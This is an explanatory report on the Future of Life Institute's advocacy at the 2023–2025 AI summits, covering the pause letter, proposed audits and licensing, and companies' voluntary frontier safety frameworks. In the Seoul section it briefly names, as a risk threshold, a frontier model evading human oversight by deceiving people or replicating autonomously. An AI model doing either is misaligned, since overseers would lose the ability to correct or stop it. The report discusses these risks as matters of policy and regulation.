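# The Future of Life Institute at the AI summits of 2023 to 2025

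## The Future of Life Institute and the three AI summits

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit organisation that campaigns for binding rules on the most powerful artificial intelligence. Between November 2023 and February 2025 it took part in three international AI summits, held at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul and in Paris. Governments ran the summits and signed the resulting documents, while FLI attended as a guest and brought its own proposals. FLI went to the first summit hopeful, but by the third, as the Washington think tank CSIS notes in *France’s AI Action Summit*, it was calling on countries not to sign.

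### The organisation and its people

Five people founded FLI in 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna, and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Tallinn had already helped found CSER, a centre in Cambridge, England, that studies threats to humanity's survival. CSER announced FLI's launch in *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). Volunteers ran FLI at first. In *About us*, FLI describes its mission as steering powerful technologies "away from extreme, large-scale risks", and it is concerned with biotechnology and nuclear technology as well as AI.

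FLI's early work was mostly research grants and public advocacy, including a short film about autonomous weapons. In January 2017 it brought more than 100 researchers to Asilomar, in California, where they drew up the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 principles for the development of AI that was among the first of its kind. FLI later lobbied in Brussels over the EU's AI Act. In FLI's own *Statement in the run-up to the Seoul AI Safety Summit*, Bello (2024) gives FLI and its partners much of the credit for the act's coverage of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT.

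Four people did most of the speaking for FLI around the summits. Tegmark, a professor at MIT, was its president and Aguirre its executive director. (Future of Life Institute's *Our people* now lists Aguirre as president and chief executive, and Tegmark as founder and chair.) Mark Brakel, the director of policy, had been an adviser to the Dutch government and a diplomat in Iraq, according to SCAI's *Mark Brakel* (2025), a contributor profile from a Singapore conference on AI. Imane Bello, who goes by Ima, ran the summit work. She had previously advised companies and non-profits on AI law and policy, according to Future of Life Institute's *Imane Bello (Ima)*. Her title was summit representative in May 2024, head of summits in January 2025, and "AI Action Summit Lead" a week later.

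### The pause letter and the case for going to governments

On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the "pause letter". FLI called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Training is the long, expensive computation that produces a new model, so a pause would have delayed the next generation of models but left existing products in use. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, that would ensure any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. If the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly, governments "should step in and institute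 a moratorium".

More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the leading AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. FLI conceded in its newsletter, *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, that the laboratories had not paused and that the "arms race" between companies had if anything intensified. Six months after that, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had sped up, with vast investments in infrastructure to train larger systems.

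Tegmark gave several interviews six months after the letter. He told Reed Albergotti of the news site Semafor, in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (2023), that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to be able to voice their worries about AI without fear of being branded "Luddite scaremongers". He gave MIT Technology Review the same account, in an interview that AIPressRoom reposted as *Six months on from the “pause” letter*. By that measure the letter did well, and Tegmark could point to Senate hearings and to politicians who now felt comfortable asking about the subject. But the measure was a convenient one to adopt afterwards, since FLI had asked for a halt. Still, the letter also appealed to governments, so FLI had at least allowed for the possibility that the laboratories would refuse.

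Tegmark said competition keeps the companies from pausing, even though their own leaders admit the danger. He compared the developers to drivers heading at full speed towards a cliff in thick fog, with a great deal of money just off the edge. Nobody knows exactly where the edge is. Many of them, he said, believe that the first to arrive will gain enough power to stop everyone behind. A company that pauses alone loses the money and the lead while the others continue, so the danger to the world remains much the same. Tegmark therefore told MIT Technology Review that companies cannot pause alone and that governments have to set standards that apply to all of them. Aguirre was less forgiving. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023), he called the companies reckless and said they were "unable or unwilling" to say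 when or how they might slow down.

Tegmark had in mind standards like those for approving medicines. A drug company cannot sell a new product until it has convinced the regulator that the benefits outweigh the risks, however long that takes. The same rule for AI would in effect bring back a pause, because work that could not meet the standard would stop until it could. Albergotti objected that by the time there is a system to test, the danger already exists. Tegmark replied that governments regulate dangerous biological research while it is still in the laboratory. He also wanted checks on buyers of large quantities of AI chips, and clear legal liability for developers whose systems cause massive harm.

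But a national regulator only has authority over developers on its own territory, and Albergotti asked what would stop China or Russia from hosting the giant computing centres that the West had restricted. Tegmark called the US-China problem "overhyped". He argued that every government has a selfish reason to stop its own companies from building something that could overthrow it, and that the Chinese Communist Party has cracked down on its technology firms harder than Washington has. In his view, each government should first gain control over its own developers, and then governments should talk to each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to avoid nuclear war.

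An intergovernmental summit is the obvious place for FLI to press its case, because only governments can bind every company, and they can cover every country only by acting together. The weakness in this argument is that a country, like a company, may be unable to stop alone because its rivals will overtake it. Handing the problem to governments would then just replace a race between companies with one between countries. Tegmark is betting that governments fear losing control of AI more than they want to lead in it. The summits provide some evidence of whether he was right.

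In September 2023, ahead of the Bletchley summit, he told Albergotti that the ideas were already there and that the next step had to be "political action now from policymakers". In FLI's statement that month, he asked that every concerned party be included, with no "second-tier" participants. FLI had urged the British government to invite China. It also wanted the governments present to accept the need for hard law, and sent them a draft declaration for that purpose.

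### What the summits were about

In its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government, as host, limited the discussion mainly to "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the time. Because this definition changes as models improve, a model at the frontier in November 2023 is well behind it now, and a rule written for frontier AI applies to different systems each year unless someone sets a fixed threshold.

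Within that field the hosts identified two kinds of risk, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is the use of AI to help with, for example, a biological attack or a cyberattack. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The British text says little more about it than that the risk could come from advanced AI whose goals people would want to match their own. FLI puts loss of control first, and its *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025) traces the danger to efforts to build autonomous systems that can act, plan and pursue goals. The British government left bias, misinformation and mass automation largely to other international bodies and to national policy, but said it did not mean to minimise them.

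One of the two lasting institutions that date from Bletchley is the AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain launched the first. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), companies at the summit agreed to let it test their frontier models before release. Other countries set up their own institutes, and several of these institutes met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024.

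The other is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries and how to reduce them. It began at Bletchley as the "State of the Science" report. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair the writing group, and the participating countries sent representatives to an advisory panel. The interim version came out on 17 May 2024, days before the Seoul summit, and covered malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and effects on society as a whole. The full report followed in January 2025. *Context and Agenda for the 2025 AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2025) describes it as the work of 100 independent experts, backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. This was a gain for FLI, because a shared view of how severe the risks are was the first thing it had asked for at Bletchley.

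The summits grew and changed. British officials had planned for about 100 participants at Bletchley, the figure CSIS uses, but the chair's summary puts attendance at about 150. In Seoul, national leaders met by video on the first day. For the second, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit day 1 and 2 programme* (2024) listed ministers or other representatives from 30 countries. France wanted a much larger summit and moved the emphasis from safety to "action". The table lists that summit's five official themes, as given in the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*.

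| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official name | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit |
| Host | United Kingdom | South Korea, with the UK as co-chair | France |
| Dates | 1–2 November 2023 | 21–22 May 2024 | 10–11 February 2025 |
| Size | About 150 representatives | Leaders by video; 30 countries, the EU and the UN on the ministers' programme | More than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries |
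| Official theme | Safety of frontier AI | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Public interest in AI; future of work; innovation and culture; trust in AI; global AI governance |
| Main document | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement (ministers) | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU (November 2023) | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU (21 May 2024). Ministers: 27 countries and the EU (22 May 2024) | 61 countries and regional blocs (shortly after the summit) |

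Published counts of signatories differ, mostly because sources count different things. Seoul produced two texts on successive days, as the Australian government explains in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). CSIS counts 11 signatories to the leaders' declaration, while the Philippine News Agency, in *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024), counts 28 to the ministers' statement. The Bletchley count is 28 without the EU and 29 with it. New Zealand added its name on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the other signatories.

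Which countries signed matters more than how many did, because FLI's argument depends on both leading AI powers, the United States and China. China signed at Bletchley and in Paris, but it is missing from the list of ministers in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The United States signed at Bletchley and in Seoul but, like Britain, refused in Paris. Bletchley is therefore the only one of the three summits at which both powers signed the same text.

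### What a declaration binds, and what a guest can do

A summit declaration is a statement of political intent. Unlike a treaty, it creates no obligations under international law, so a government can drop it without breaking any law. The wording of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) reflects this. Its signatories "affirm" and "resolve", "encourage" developers to be transparent, and accept that their approaches may differ according to national circumstances. They set no penalties and gave nobody the power to inspect a laboratory. The promises that 16 companies made at Seoul are also voluntary; Bello calls them a "non-binding minimum standard". A declaration can still start work that outlasts it, such as the safety institutes and the scientific report, but it cannot make a company wait, as FLI wants the law to do.

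FLI's position was weaker still, since civil society groups neither negotiate the text nor sign it. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists FLI as one of 46 "academia and civil society" organisations confirmed to attend Bletchley. Such groups can send proposals in advance and speak in the sessions open to them. FLI sent proposals before every summit, in September 2023 for Bletchley, on the eve of the Seoul meeting, and twice for Paris, with an interim set in November 2024 and a final one on 6 February 2025. At Bletchley, civil society representatives met world leaders and AI developers on the second day, and the Seoul programme included them in the ministers' session. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* lists Tegmark among the civil society figures in Paris.

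It is hard to tell from outside how much any of this influences governments. When Britain confirmed that it had invited China to Bletchley, FLI's newsletter reported the news with the words "As encouraged by FLI". FLI had encouraged the invitation, but that does not establish that Britain invited China because of it.

The press is the only channel FLI can use without an invitation from the host. Around the anniversary of the pause letter, Brakel spoke to Euronews, *Le Figaro* and *Les Echos*, and Tegmark spoke to Wired and *The Guardian*, among others. Before the Paris summit, FLI also built an audience in the host city with a newsletter on the preparations and a series of "AI Safety Breakfasts", which it describes in *AI Safety Summits*. The first speaker was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the pause letter.

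## The Bletchley Park summit and FLI's draft declaration

*FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) is the fullest account of what FLI wanted from Bletchley. It came out on 10 September, about seven weeks before the summit. Tegmark and Aguirre signed the opening letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. Brakel was the contact.

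FLI wanted governments to agree on how severe and urgent the risks are. It also wanted them to make clear that the problem is global, that some solutions need a single worldwide response, and that governments must intervene urgently, "including hard law where appropriate" (rules that a court or regulator can enforce). The UK government had published its own five objectives on 4 September, and none mentioned legislation.

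### The draft declaration

FLI supplied a text for governments to adopt. In it they would declare that increasingly powerful AI could have catastrophic consequences, that the public sector must lead in reducing the risks, and that no country can contain them within its borders. They would agree to meet every six months, to spend more public money on AI safety research, and to encourage leading companies to share information with Britain's task force on foundation models. Each government would also write a national AI safety strategy containing seven measures:

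- Standards for advanced AI, with tests and thresholds for deciding when a capability is dangerous.
- Mandatory audits before release. Independent outsiders would check a potentially dangerous system for harmful capabilities and for whether people can control it. If it failed, the developer could not deploy it.
- Monitoring of large computing clusters. Training the most capable systems takes giant data centres with several thousand advanced chips, so a government that knows where the chips are also knows who could be training such a system.
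- Safety protocols to keep anyone from developing, deploying or stealing systems with dangerous capabilities.
- Limits on open release above set capability thresholds. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, it cannot take the model back, and FLI warned that consumer hardware can be enough to adapt one for cyberattacks or for designing pathogens.
- Better cybersecurity at the leading AI companies, immediately.
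- Changes to liability law, so that company leaders have a financial reason to avoid excessive risks.

Audits and liability complement each other. An audit can stop a dangerous release, and the threat of a lawsuit gives a company reason to worry about dangers that auditors didn't think to test for.

FLI went further in a roadmap attached to the draft. Governments would map large concentrations of chips, require developers to report large training runs, and eventually license those runs. To get a licence, a developer would have to show that it had taken the required precautions. Licensing comes closest of these proposals to the pause letter, because a regulator could refuse permission before the model exists. An audit before release happens after the developer has built the model, when someone may already have stolen it. Even so, FLI left licensing out of the text it wanted governments to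 adopt.

The draft's most ambitious promise was to set up a working group to design a global agency. The agency would identify risks, promote agreement on standards (including thresholds that risky capabilities should not exceed) and help with enforcement. FLI wanted a blueprint ready for the next summit, which it suggested holding in May 2024, so the group would have had about six months.

Besides China, FLI wanted Britain to involve Brazil, the EU, India, Japan and the United States in the summit. It told the United States and China to talk openly about AI despite their rivalry, as they must about climate change. FLI campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but it asked Britain to leave them off the agenda because a treaty process was already emerging elsewhere and too many subjects could hold up progress on civilian AI.

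### The Scorecard and the Safety Standards Policy

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023) on 30 October, two days before the summit. It compared 17 proposals for governing AI on 12 criteria, such as registration, outside audits and liability. The British government's paper on safety processes met five criteria, as did Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company intends to apply as its models become more capable. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same day as the scorecard, met six, and FLI's own policy met 11.

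FLI chose the criteria, so a high score mostly means that a proposal resembles FLI's. FLI wrote that its framework "largely reflects a broader consensus among AI policy experts". By its count, nine of the 17 proposals required independent audits, which gives that claim some support, but only four, including FLI's, set numerical limits on risk.

The Safety Standards Policy uses four AI Safety Levels (ASL), the first three based on Anthropic's. Unlike under Anthropic's policy, a government, rather than the company, decides whether a system is safe enough.

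| Level | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program | No requirement | No requirement |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous capabilities, but not yet useful to an attacker | Registration with a national authority | Safety audits by national authorities wherever people can use the model |
| ASL-3 | More than 10²⁶ calculations in training, or a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy | A national authority approves the safety plan | National authorities approve the developer's estimate that the risk of major harm is below a set limit |
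| ASL-4 | More than 10²⁷ calculations in training, or the potential to lead to AI that matches experts at all economically valuable mental work | An international agency approves the safety plan | The agency certifies a formal proof that the model meets its safety specifications |

Either computation or capability is enough to put a system in a level. Using both makes sense, because a regulator can calculate the computation before training starts but cannot be sure of the capabilities until afterwards. Until the international agency existed, an ASL-4 system would need the approval of the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and three other countries each have a veto. The required proof would be even harder to obtain. Nobody in 2023 could prove mathematically that a large language model was controllable or shared human values, so the policy in practice banned ASL-4 systems.

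FLI wanted an immediate pause on every system that fell short of these standards, yet it ended the paper with "let's not pause AI". By this it meant that most of the benefits people want, such as better medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, do not depend on training ever-larger models.

### What the governments agreed

The Bletchley Declaration describes the danger in terms close to those of FLI's draft. It states that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do. It expresses particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. It also states that many of the risks are international and call for cooperation.

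The signatories differed from FLI on how to respond to the risks. Under FLI's draft, governments would regulate advanced AI like other dangerous technologies. The signatories gave developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and asked countries to consider regulation that was "pro-innovation and proportionate". They set themselves the tasks of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing policies in their own countries. The table compares FLI's main requests with the outcome.

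| FLI's request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Involve China | Met: China took part and signed |
| A second summit in May 2024, then one every six months | Met at first: Seoul followed in May 2024, but Paris came almost nine months later |
| Leave autonomous weapons off the agenda | Met: military AI was not a main subject on either day |
| Ask companies for their safety plans in advance | Largely met: seven companies published safety policies on 27 October |
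| More public money for safety research | Partly met: Britain and the United States announced safety institutes, but the declaration contains no funding promise |
| Mandatory independent audits before release | Voluntary form only: some countries and companies agreed on testing led by governments |
| Limits on open release | Not met: participants debated the subject without settling it |
| Monitoring of computing clusters, and new liability law | Not met: neither is in the declaration |
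| Licensing of large training runs | Not met: on the agenda of one roundtable, but absent from its conclusions |
| A working group on a global agency | Not met: signatories preferred existing international bodies and future summits |

The testing agreement is the hardest of these to judge. Eleven governments and eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, joined it, according to *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), a collection of Oxford researchers' views in Science in Parliament. It gave governments an early look at new models but no power to block a release. TIME's *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023) noted that Sunak gave few details about the companies' promise of early access.

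Some of FLI's more demanding ideas did come up in closed sessions. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarizes the eight roundtables held on the first day. In the session on loss of control, chaired by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, participants thought that existing models posed no existential risk but concluded that it might be suitable to restrict some frontier development more tightly, or even pause it, while safety research continued. Donelan's group agreed that company policies were "just the baseline" and no substitute for regulation.

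According to the UK government's summary as chair, participants on the second day suggested that voluntary promises would eventually need a legal basis. Some proposed that governments might sometimes presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, which is close to FLI's policy. Participants agreed to return to these ideas at later summits. The summary does not attribute these ideas to particular governments, so it does not show how much official support they had.

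Ministers disagreed in public. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, told Computer Weekly that the companies' safety policies were "a bit like school kids marking their own homework" and that she wanted regulation as fast as possible. Her German counterpart, Volker Wissing, told DW, "We want the best technology, not the best regulators" (*AI*, 2023). With two EU members this far apart, a two-day meeting of 28 countries was always unlikely to produce binding audits.

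Like the invitation to China, the requests that Britain met are weak evidence of FLI's influence, because other organisations were giving similar advice and some had better access. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank whose president chaired one of the roundtables, reports that its staff worked with Britain behind the scenes. They argued for testing before release and for an international panel of experts, and helped to sketch out an AI institute. Nothing in the British documents connects the choice of guests or dates to FLI. The requests that Britain met in full were also the easy ones, because none required a country to change its laws.

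### How Brakel and Tegmark saw it

In *Mark Brakel on the UK AI Summit and the Future of AI*, a podcast that FLI recorded on the morning of the summit's second day and released on 17 November, Brakel called the shared statement on catastrophic risk a milestone. He also recalled that FLI had asked for a follow-up within six months and said he was "super happy that the Brits agreed to that". His comment implies that FLI had more influence than anyone has shown.

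Brakel thought China's presence set the summit apart from every other discussion of AI. Britain had at first invited the Chinese government only for the first day, he said, and had extended the invitation about three days earlier to the smaller second day, which Sunak was to chair. American and Chinese representatives had shared a stage, and Brakel doubted that this would have happened at a summit in Washington or Beijing. Without meetings that included both powers, he feared that each would gather its own group of countries around its own rules.

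Brakel was less satisfied with the legal results. Despite the "pomp and ceremony", he said, the summit had created no enforcement agencies or hard law, and he hoped the next one would take up both. The podcast's host, Gus Docker, asked whether company policies like Anthropic's were the realistic option. Brakel thought them useful to lawmakers but too narrow, since they include no duty to register a model and no liability for massive harm. He added that in February he would have laughed at anyone who predicted a government summit on AI safety that year, so it was too early to settle for the "lowest common denominator". His point about how quickly politics can move is fair, but so far governments had mostly become more willing to meet and talk, which is much easier for them than regulating their own companies.

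Brakel also wanted any enforcement body to start with the countries whose AI poses the greatest risks to the world, because waiting for all 193 members of the United Nations would take too long.

Some critics thought regulation would mainly help the largest companies. Felipe Thomaz, a professor of marketing at Oxford, told Science in Parliament that the biggest developers had successfully lobbied for the testing agreement because requiring government approval would keep smaller competitors out. The agreement was voluntary, so this objection applies better to FLI's licensing plan than to anything governments agreed at Bletchley. Brakel acknowledged a trade-off in the podcast. He said licensing has also concentrated the pharmaceutical industry, and society accepts that because there is some evidence that the medicines work.

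Tegmark spoke to reporters at the end of the first day, after a week of public argument over whether existential risk or immediate harm deserved priority. Bloomberg's *AI doomers take center stage at the UK's AI Summit* quotes him as saying that "this debate is starting to melt away". He said that people who fear loss of control had realised they must support those who warn about immediate harms, "to get them as allies" in putting safety standards in place.

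### The objection about present harms

Several of those potential allies were unhappy with the summit. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argued in Science in Parliament that the organisers had in effect ignored an "exceptional portfolio of research" on AI ethics, regulation and safety by focusing on frontier AI, long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism. He said researchers already know the risks of today's systems and have worked out ways to address them, and asked why governments were reluctant to take any step towards hard regulation. Lulu Shi, of Oxford's education department, called the focus on extinction dangerous because it draws attention away from surveillance technologies already used to punish marginalised people.

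Trade unions and campaign groups also objected to the guest list. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) describes an open letter with more than 100 signatories that called for communities, civil society and workers to be included. In response to the general complaint, Matt Clifford, who helped organise the summit for Sunak, said that the summit was about "next year's models" and that people overstate the difference between short-term and long-term risk. One of the eight roundtables dealt with harm to democracy, civil rights and equality, but this was a small part of a programme about frontier AI.

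FLI had proposed a session on existing harms and listed it ahead of its sessions on accidents and misuse. One case it suggested was Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that wrongly demanded repayments from people on welfare. The other was the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, which Brakel, who is Dutch, described in the podcast. An algorithm that considered people's second nationality helped put families on a fraud list, often with no grounds. Some had to repay as much as ten years of benefits at once, with interest. The authorities took children away from some parents who could no longer provide for them, and some people killed themselves. FLI proposed van Huffelen and Catherine Holmes, who had led the Australian inquiry, as speakers. Van Huffelen attended, but the published summaries of the roundtables mention neither scandal.

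Mittelstadt's criticism therefore applies more to the British programme than to the one FLI proposed, but it does apply to FLI's rules. Both scandals involved simple algorithms with no potential for catastrophe, so the Safety Standards Policy would probably have classed them as ASL-1, with no registration, audit or liability for the developer. Brakel looked to other laws for such cases. He praised the US government's AI Bill of Rights, which guides federal agencies in their own use of algorithms, for reducing this kind of harm, and he thought Biden's executive order had shown that one instrument could cover both present and future risks.

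## The Seoul summit and the dispute over voluntary promises

FLI asked for much less at Seoul than it had before Bletchley. Bello wrote its statement, which FLI published on 20 May 2024, the day before the summit opened. Most of its requests concerned cooperation between governments on safety research. It did not call for licensing of training runs, monitoring of chips, limits on open release or new liability law, all of which FLI had proposed in 2023.

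### A shorter list of requests

FLI still asked for laws. Bello wanted "compatible binding guardrails", meaning legally enforceable national rules that do not contradict one another, but she did not say what the rules should require. She also wanted credible outside evaluations of advanced models but, unlike the 2023 draft, mentioned no consequence for a bad result. She wanted governments to work together on tests, data sets and risk thresholds.

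FLI's main request was for the AI safety institutes to formalize their cooperation and appoint a coordinator. Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced institutes of their own, in addition to the British and American ones, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. Several institutes testing the same few models could easily duplicate one another's work or set conflicting standards, and a coordinator would be an easy way to prevent this. Bello hoped that it would also help prepare for an international AI agency, which the UN Secretary-General had called for. FLI had the same goal as in 2023 but was now asking for a much smaller first step.

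The timing probably explains some of this modesty. Bello could already name the texts that leaders and ministers were about to adopt, so it was too late to offer a rival draft. Governments could still appoint a coordinator after the summit without reopening those texts.

The leaders at Seoul partly met FLI's requests. On 21 May 2024, alongside their declaration, they adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, published by the UK government. CSIS describes it as a statement of intent for the AI safety institutes to cooperate as a network. This is weaker than the formal arrangement FLI wanted.

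The next day, the ministers agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a frontier model's capabilities pose severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Their two examples were meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and the ability to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating autonomously. The Bletchley Declaration had been vaguer about control, so this was a gain for FLI, though the ministers put off setting the thresholds. China took part in person but did not sign, although one Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, signed the companies' promises.

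### What the companies promised

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day. The 16 signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, as well as Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates.

Each company was to publish a safety framework explaining how it would handle severe risks before the next summit in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text of the commitments. A company sets thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explains how it chose them and gives examples. It assesses its models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. If a model reaches a threshold, the company applies safeguards and continues only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold.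 The company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard is enough.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls promises of this kind "if-then commitments". OpenAI's framework contains a typical one, which the evaluation group METR quotes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it can give real help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI will not release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI also requires safeguards during the model's development.

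As written, the promise to stop is close to what FLI wanted in the pause letter, since a company might have to halt work on an unfinished model. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its safeguards work. It consults its home government only "as appropriate" and may change its approach if it publishes the reasons.

Brakel welcomed the commitments but told Euronews that "goodwill alone is not sufficient". He wanted standards and oversight written into law, and said that companies that are sincere about safety should support this. But a company that doesn't is not necessarily insincere. It could fully intend to keep its promises and still worry that a statute would fix the thresholds before anyone knew how to measure the risks. FLI's older argument about competition is better because it applies even to sincere companies.

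A recent precedent also supported Brakel. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of four major developers had yet to give the British institute the early access they had agreed to at Bletchley. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

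### How far the companies kept their word

The deadline passed in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the 16, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. This is a strict test, and some companies were still working on their frameworks. xAI, for instance, had only a draft and published the final version in August.

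Four more companies joined after Seoul, bringing the total to 20 signatories. By METR's count, 12 of them had published a framework by December 2025, including ten of the original 16. The other eight, a figure also given in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), include all three Chinese signatories. Most of the 12 frameworks date from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), so the deadline may well have pushed companies to publish. New laws in the EU and California also gave them reason to.

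*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, scores the promises in the 12 documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and it compares a young industry with others that have had decades to develop their methods. Even so, a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could do far better without inventing new practices. The table compares the main promises with the frameworks.

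| Promise at Seoul | What the 12 frameworks contain |
|---|---|
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk, so that it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed them | METR finds capability thresholds in nine. Stelling and colleagues score all 12 below 25% for defining how much risk the company will accept |
| Explain how safeguards will keep risks below the thresholds | For loss of control, the median score is 6%. Companies mostly describe research they intend to do |
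| Stop if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | METR finds conditions for halting development in eight and for halting deployment in nine, but most companies use phrases such as "may consider" |
| Explain what part outsiders play | Anthropic and G42 promise roughly annual outside reviews of compliance. No company promises not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings |

These scores measure documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. xAI's framework and its conduct are both worrying. Its draft framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and the final framework a month later no longer included them. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's testing, although it had promised to share evaluation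 results.

Some companies also made their safeguards depend on their competitors. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its requirements if a rival without equivalent safeguards was already creating much the same risk. Google DeepMind now allows itself to justify a release on the grounds that it adds little to the risk competitors have already created. If one company lowers its standards, the others have grounds to lower theirs. FLI wants governments to end this race. A later version of the study notes that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The Seoul text calls only for an explanation when a company changes its approach, and Anthropic gave a lengthy one.

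The law has since moved some way toward Brakel's position. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Developers can comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that also requires a framework. But companies still write most of their own frameworks, and commitments are hard to violate if they are vague.

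The US government continues to rely on voluntary promises. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). FLI's position has hardly changed since Seoul. In June 2026 FLI's president called an earlier White House order a step in the right direction but said "voluntary frameworks are not enough".

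### Tegmark's charge of distraction

Tegmark was in Seoul too, and he went further than Brakel. In a Guardian interview published on 25 May, he accused big technology companies of drawing attention away from the existential risk of AI. Times News (2024) and the Future of Life Institute's *Notes on the AI Seoul Summit* both summarize his argument.

Tegmark began by comparing AI to nuclear physics. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor. It harmed nobody, but it proved that people could sustain a chain reaction, and the United States tested an atomic bomb less than three years later. Tegmark sees a similar warning in AI models that pass the Turing test, meaning that people talking to them cannot tell them from humans. He cited the concerns of Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another leading AI scientist.

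The comparison is a good reason to take early signs seriously, but it gives little indication of how much time is left. Physicists in 1942 understood how a chain reaction could lead to a bomb, whereas there is no comparable theory of how fluent conversation leads to loss of control. Tegmark therefore has to rely on the judgement of scientists like Bengio and Hinton, and other experts disagree with them.

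Governments had not regulated AI in response to this warning, and Tegmark blamed lobbying. He believed that AI companies had helped to move the discussion from extinction to a broader idea of safety, and that this delays regulation. He compared them to the tobacco industry. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* describes how the heads of several American cigarette companies met in December 1953 to discuss the scientific findings on smoking. They decided to ask for more research instead of fighting the findings directly, which gave governments a reason to wait for as long as the question seemed open.

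The Seoul agenda is the evidence for a similar shift in AI. Innovation and inclusivity had joined safety as priorities, according to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The ministers spent one session on serious risks and the work of the safety institutes, and another on sustainability and resilience.

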